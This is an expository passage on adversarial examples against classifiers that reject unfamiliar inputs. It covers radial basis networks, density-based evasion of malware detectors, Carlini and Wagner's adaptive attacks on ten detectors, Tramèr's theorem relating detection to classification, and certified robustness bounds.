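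### A radial basis network with a rejection threshold

*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) tested rejection directly. A small convolutional network computes ten features f(x) from an MNIST digit, and the last layer turns them into a distance for each class k. The most accurate version used

dₖ(x) = ‖Aₖᵀf(x) + bₖ‖₁

where Aₖ and bₖ contain trained numbers. The expression inside the bars produces two values, and the distance is the sum of their sizes. The network chooses the class with the smallest distance, but rejects the image if even that distance is above a threshold T. During training, the loss reduces the distance to the correct class and pushes the other distances beyond a margin.

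Each distance depends on only two combinations of the ten features, so the features can change by any amount in at least eight independent directions without changing that distance. The region that the network accepts as a given digit is therefore unbounded even in feature space, like the slab in which a tent unit is active.

Without rejection, the network labelled 99.22% of clean test digits correctly. The researchers then chose thresholds that lowered this to 98% or 95%. Of the 10,000 test digits, the network then rejects about 120 (at 98%) or 420 (at 95%) that it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

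The researchers attacked the first 100 test images with FGSM, iterated FGSM and a method that follows the gradient itself, aiming for each of the nine wrong digits in turn. The table shows how many of those nine digits each attack got the network to output, on average, per image. "Noise" means that they added random noise to the training images.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Gradient |
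|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.06 | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary, noise | 99.12 | 2.18 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Radial basis | 98 | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| Radial basis, noise | 98 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Radial basis | 95 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.25 |
| Radial basis, noise | 95 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

With the stricter threshold and noisy training, few attacks succeeded. With the looser threshold and ordinary training, the iterated attack caused almost four times as many images to be classified as the wrong digit as it did on the ordinary network. Its perturbations were also larger, with an average Euclidean distance of 4.9 compared with 1.4, so the counts are not directly comparable. Iterated FGSM did worse than one-step FGSM even on the ordinary networks, which suggests that its default settings were too weak.

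The researchers took all their attacks from a public toolbox and describe none that accounted for the rejection threshold. When an attack only had to lower the score of the correct digit, the network rejected most of the altered images, an outcome the researchers call "not harmful". An attack aimed at a particular wrong digit is a better test, because reducing the distance to that digit also makes the network more likely to accept the image.

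The strongest attack the researchers used, L-BFGS, searches for a small perturbation that makes the network choose a particular wrong digit, and it often found one. The average Euclidean distance from the original image was 1.4 for the ordinary network and 2.0 for the radial basis network with 98% accuracy. With noise in training, the distances were 2.1 and 3.2 respectively, so the radial basis network was harder to fool in both cases but still vulnerable. The researchers add that some of the altered images had begun to look like the target digit, so the new label may be reasonable for those images.

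Tightening the threshold from 98% to 95% reduced the average distance to the adversarial examples found from 2.0 to 1.8. Both versions use the same trained network, and the looser one accepts every input the stricter one accepts, so tightening the threshold cannot have brought adversarial examples closer. Either the average at 95% covers only the easier images, on which the attack still succeeded, or the search at 98% missed some smaller perturbations.

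Rejection accounted for little of the network's resistance to transferred adversarial images. The 98% network mislabelled 0.55% of the L-BFGS images that had fooled the ordinary network and rejected 2.22%. It accepted the other 97% and labelled them correctly. These images were still inside the active region, but the radial basis network's class boundaries were in different places from the ordinary network's.

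### Searching for an input that is wrong and accepted

An attacker who knows about the rejection rule can search for a small perturbation that both gives the wrong label and passes the acceptance test. With a localised network, this can also help the attacker find a perturbation, because a term that rewards resemblance to familiar data can supply a gradient where the network has none.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, built such a term into an attack on malware detectors. Their attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and minimises

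g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

while keeping x within a fixed distance of x⁰. Here g is the detector's score for malice, and the sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ. The sum estimates how densely legitimate files surround x, h sets how far the influence of each one reaches, and λ sets how much the density matters. With λ = 0, the attack follows the detector's score alone and can end in a flat region with no data, where the file may or may not pass.

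In the earlier one-dimensional example, PGD stalled at 1.1, in the gap before class B's region, which runs from 2 to 4. An attacker can get past this point by adding a density term, exp(−(x − 3)²/4), centred on a class B example at 3. The term's slope at 1.1 is 0.39, so PGD can move again, and five more steps of 0.2 take it to 2.1, where the network accepts the input as B.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors that count keywords in PDF files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to evade a linear detector, even without the density term. A support vector machine with Gaussian units resisted better, but adding the density term with λ = 500 let the attack evade at least one version of it significantly more often. This term helped even more clearly against neural networks, whose scores were so flat for many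 malicious files that the attack could not start without the density term.

Biggio and colleagues nevertheless saw an advantage in localised units. If a detector encloses the legitimate files more tightly, the attacker has to imitate them more closely, and a malicious file may be unable to do so because it must still contain a working exploit. They also expected the tighter boundary to cause more false alarms. The argument is weaker for images, because an altered digit is constrained only by the limit on the perturbation.

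A Gaussian process classifier can reject unfamiliar inputs in a more refined way. Like a radial basis network, it adds up responses centred on the training examples, but it also calculates an uncertainty that increases with distance from them. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) found that even simple thresholds on this uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios.

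In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers by searching for the smallest perturbation that made the classifier more than 95% confident in the wrong class and no more uncertain than it had been about the original input. They used pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a spam dataset. They report success on every input, although the confidence often stopped at about 94.8%, just short of the target.

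Requiring low uncertainty barely increased the perturbation the attacker needed. For 3s and 8s, the average perturbation per feature rose from 0.029 to 0.030, and for 1s and 9s it stayed at 0.053. The altered images also misled Bayesian neural networks, which often misclassified them with high confidence and low uncertainty. The networks were less confident about some of the images they classified correctly, so a threshold on uncertainty would have accepted errors and rejected correct answers.

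### Ten detectors and an attacker who knew about them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten of the detectors they examined. The one most like a localised network takes the features from the last hidden layer and compares them with those of training images from the predicted class. Its density score is

D(x) = average over s of exp(−‖F(x) − F(s)‖²/σ²)

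where F gives the features and s runs over those training images. The detector rejects x if D(x) is below a threshold. It is in effect a layer of Gaussian units in feature space, with one unit for each training image.

On CIFAR-10, this detector failed even against an attack that was not designed to evade it. In 80% of cases the adversarial example had a higher density than the original photograph, so no threshold could have separated the two. This is also direct evidence against the second premise, at least in feature space, because the adversarial examples did not lie farther from the data than real photographs did.

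The detector worked better on MNIST, where it caught the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. The adaptive version minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ℓ(x′) + max(−log D(x′) − m, 0)]

where ℓ penalises any label other than the chosen wrong one and c balances the two goals. Carlini and Wagner set m so that the last term vanished only when the image had a higher density than half of the training images. They first found an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusted it until the detector accepted it. The average Euclidean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. The detector had made attacks harder without preventing them. Nor did the attacker need the defender's data, since a separate 5% of the training set was enough to estimate the density.

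A detector based on dropout, which rejects an image when randomly thinned copies of the network disagree, was the hardest to evade. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to a badly scaled objective, replaced it with one that fooled many thinned copies at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. The first attack alone would have made the detector look much stronger than it was, so a failed adaptive attack does not prove robustness.

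Another of the ten detectors relied on the black borders of MNIST images, which typical attacks brighten slightly. It had no comparable cue on CIFAR-10, and it missed attacks designed not to brighten the borders. If the long-retrained finite Gaussian network depends on the same black pixels, an attacker might avoid rejection by altering only the pen strokes.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many adversarial examples a detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of genuine inputs. A detector with 60% overall accuracy might never reject a genuine input and still catch a useful share of attacks, or it might reject genuine inputs too often to be usable.

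### Detection at ε and classification at ε/2

Tramèr proved that, apart from computing time, rejecting an adversarial example and naming its correct class differ in difficulty by only a factor of two in the size of the perturbation. If a network achieves some level of robust accuracy with rejection at distance ε, one can use it to build a classifier that never rejects and has at least the same ordinary robust accuracy at ε/2.

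The new classifier first runs the original network and, if the network assigns a class, returns that class. If the network rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the network accepts, and returns that image's label.

Suppose the network is robust with rejection at ε = 0.3 around a particular image of a 3, and an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.15. If the network rejects the attacked image, a search for an accepted image within 0.15 of it must succeed, because the original is within that distance and the network accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3 from the original, and the network labels every image it accepts within that distance as a 3.

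The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a certain number of transmission errors can correct half as many. Finding a nearby accepted image is easy for a localised network whose active region consists of balls of equal radius around the training images, with distances measured in the same way. The nearest training image has the nearest ball, so the classifier can use its label. For most networks, however, this search is a hard optimisation problem, which makes the construction too slow to use.

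It is useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors into robust accuracy with rejection, then compared them with the robust accuracy of strong classifiers at half the distance. The results for twelve of the detectors implied that a classifier far better than any known at the time was possible. The table shows four of the claims.

| Data and distance | Detector's claim | Known classifier at half the distance |
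|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum change | at least 98% at 0.5 | 94% |
| MNIST, Euclidean | at least 74% at 8.9 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | at least 75% at 2.9 | 30% |
| ImageNet, maximum change | at least 76% at 10/255 | 30% |

The MNIST claim at 8.9 cannot be taken at face value, because that distance is well above the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often substitute a genuine digit from another class. Most of the detectors' designers had tested only fixed attacks that did not try to evade detection. Carlini and Wagner had already fooled the detector in the first row on every image they tried, although they measured Euclidean distance.

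The long-retrained finite Gaussian network would also fail this check. If its 97% held against every attack at ε = 0.5, a classifier with 97% accuracy at ε = 0.25 would have to exist, and it would beat the 94% in the table. Grezes did not claim robustness against every attack, but reporting zero successful FGSM attacks can easily give that impression.

Tramèr's theorem does not show that robust detection is impossible. Human vision suggests that robust classifiers exist, and an exhaustive search might in principle achieve robustness that fast networks cannot. Tramèr doubts that it would, because known limits on robustness seem to come from too little data rather than too little computation, and the construction needs no extra data. The proof also applies only to distances that obey the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a sticker's size does not obey it. Finally, the theorem covers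 only small changes to real inputs, so a network can still be very good at rejecting noise.

### What certified bounds can guarantee

The best response to these attacks is a certificate, a proof that covers every input in a stated region, so even a stronger attack cannot find an exception there. The certificate's value still depends on the region and on what is proved, because proving that a network has low confidence does not show that it classifies inputs correctly.

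Hein and colleagues' bound for Gaussian units can guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, even under attack. In the earlier example with γ = 1, all ten class probabilities stay between 0.09 and 0.11 at any point more than 2.6 from every training image. A random noise image is about 16 from the digits, and an attack with ε = 0.3 can move it by at most 8.4. This leaves it at least 7.6 away, so no attack of that size can make the network confident. With the wider units of γ = 0.05, the bound applies only beyond 11.8, so the guarantee holds only up to about ε = 0.15.

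The guarantee for γ = 1 also applies to a new handwritten digit at a distance of 4.5 from the nearest training image, so the network is certain to reject that digit too.

For images close to the data, a certified classifier can serve as a detector by accepting an image only if it can prove that every image within ε/2 gets the same label. Suppose the classifier is robust at ε/2 around an original image, and an attacker moves that image by ε and gets a wrong label. The point halfway between the two images is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly because it is close enough to the original. That label differs from the attacked image's label, so the proof for the attacked image fails and the detector rejects it.

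Tramèr compared certified results on CIFAR-10 from 2020 and 2021. A classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A purpose-built detector had a certified robust accuracy with rejection of 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Rejection therefore roughly doubled the perturbation that a network could provably withstand, as the theorem would suggest, but only for about a third of the images.

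Smith and colleagues instead certified how many inputs, such as pixels, an attacker must change to turn a two-class Gaussian process classifier's confident prediction into a confident prediction of the other class. They defined "confident" by the scores of the highest- and lowest-scoring 5% of training examples. Their method divides the input space into slices and calculates, for each training example, the most that its Gaussian response could raise the score as one input changes. Adding these limits gives an upper bound on the effect of that input, and adding the largest bounds shows how many inputs the attacker needs.

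In a test with three inputs, the score had to change by 3.97 to move from a confident prediction of one class to a confident prediction of the other. Altering any two inputs could change it by at most 3.94, so an attacker had to alter all three. The largest change among a million trial perturbations of two inputs was 3.49, which suggests the 3.94 bound was fairly tight. On images of the digits 3 and 5 reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, an attacker had to change at least three pixels, and accuracy was just over 80%. On full-size digits, some versions of the classifier required changes to dozens of pixels.

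This protection came from wide units, which reduced the influence of each pixel and so made the score change more slowly. In the test with three inputs, the width parameter was more than twice the distance between the class centres, so there was no empty gap in which to reject an attacked input. The bound does not prevent an attacker from making the classifier uncertain. It also limits only how many pixels change, so it does not rule out an attack like FGSM that changes nearly all of them slightly.
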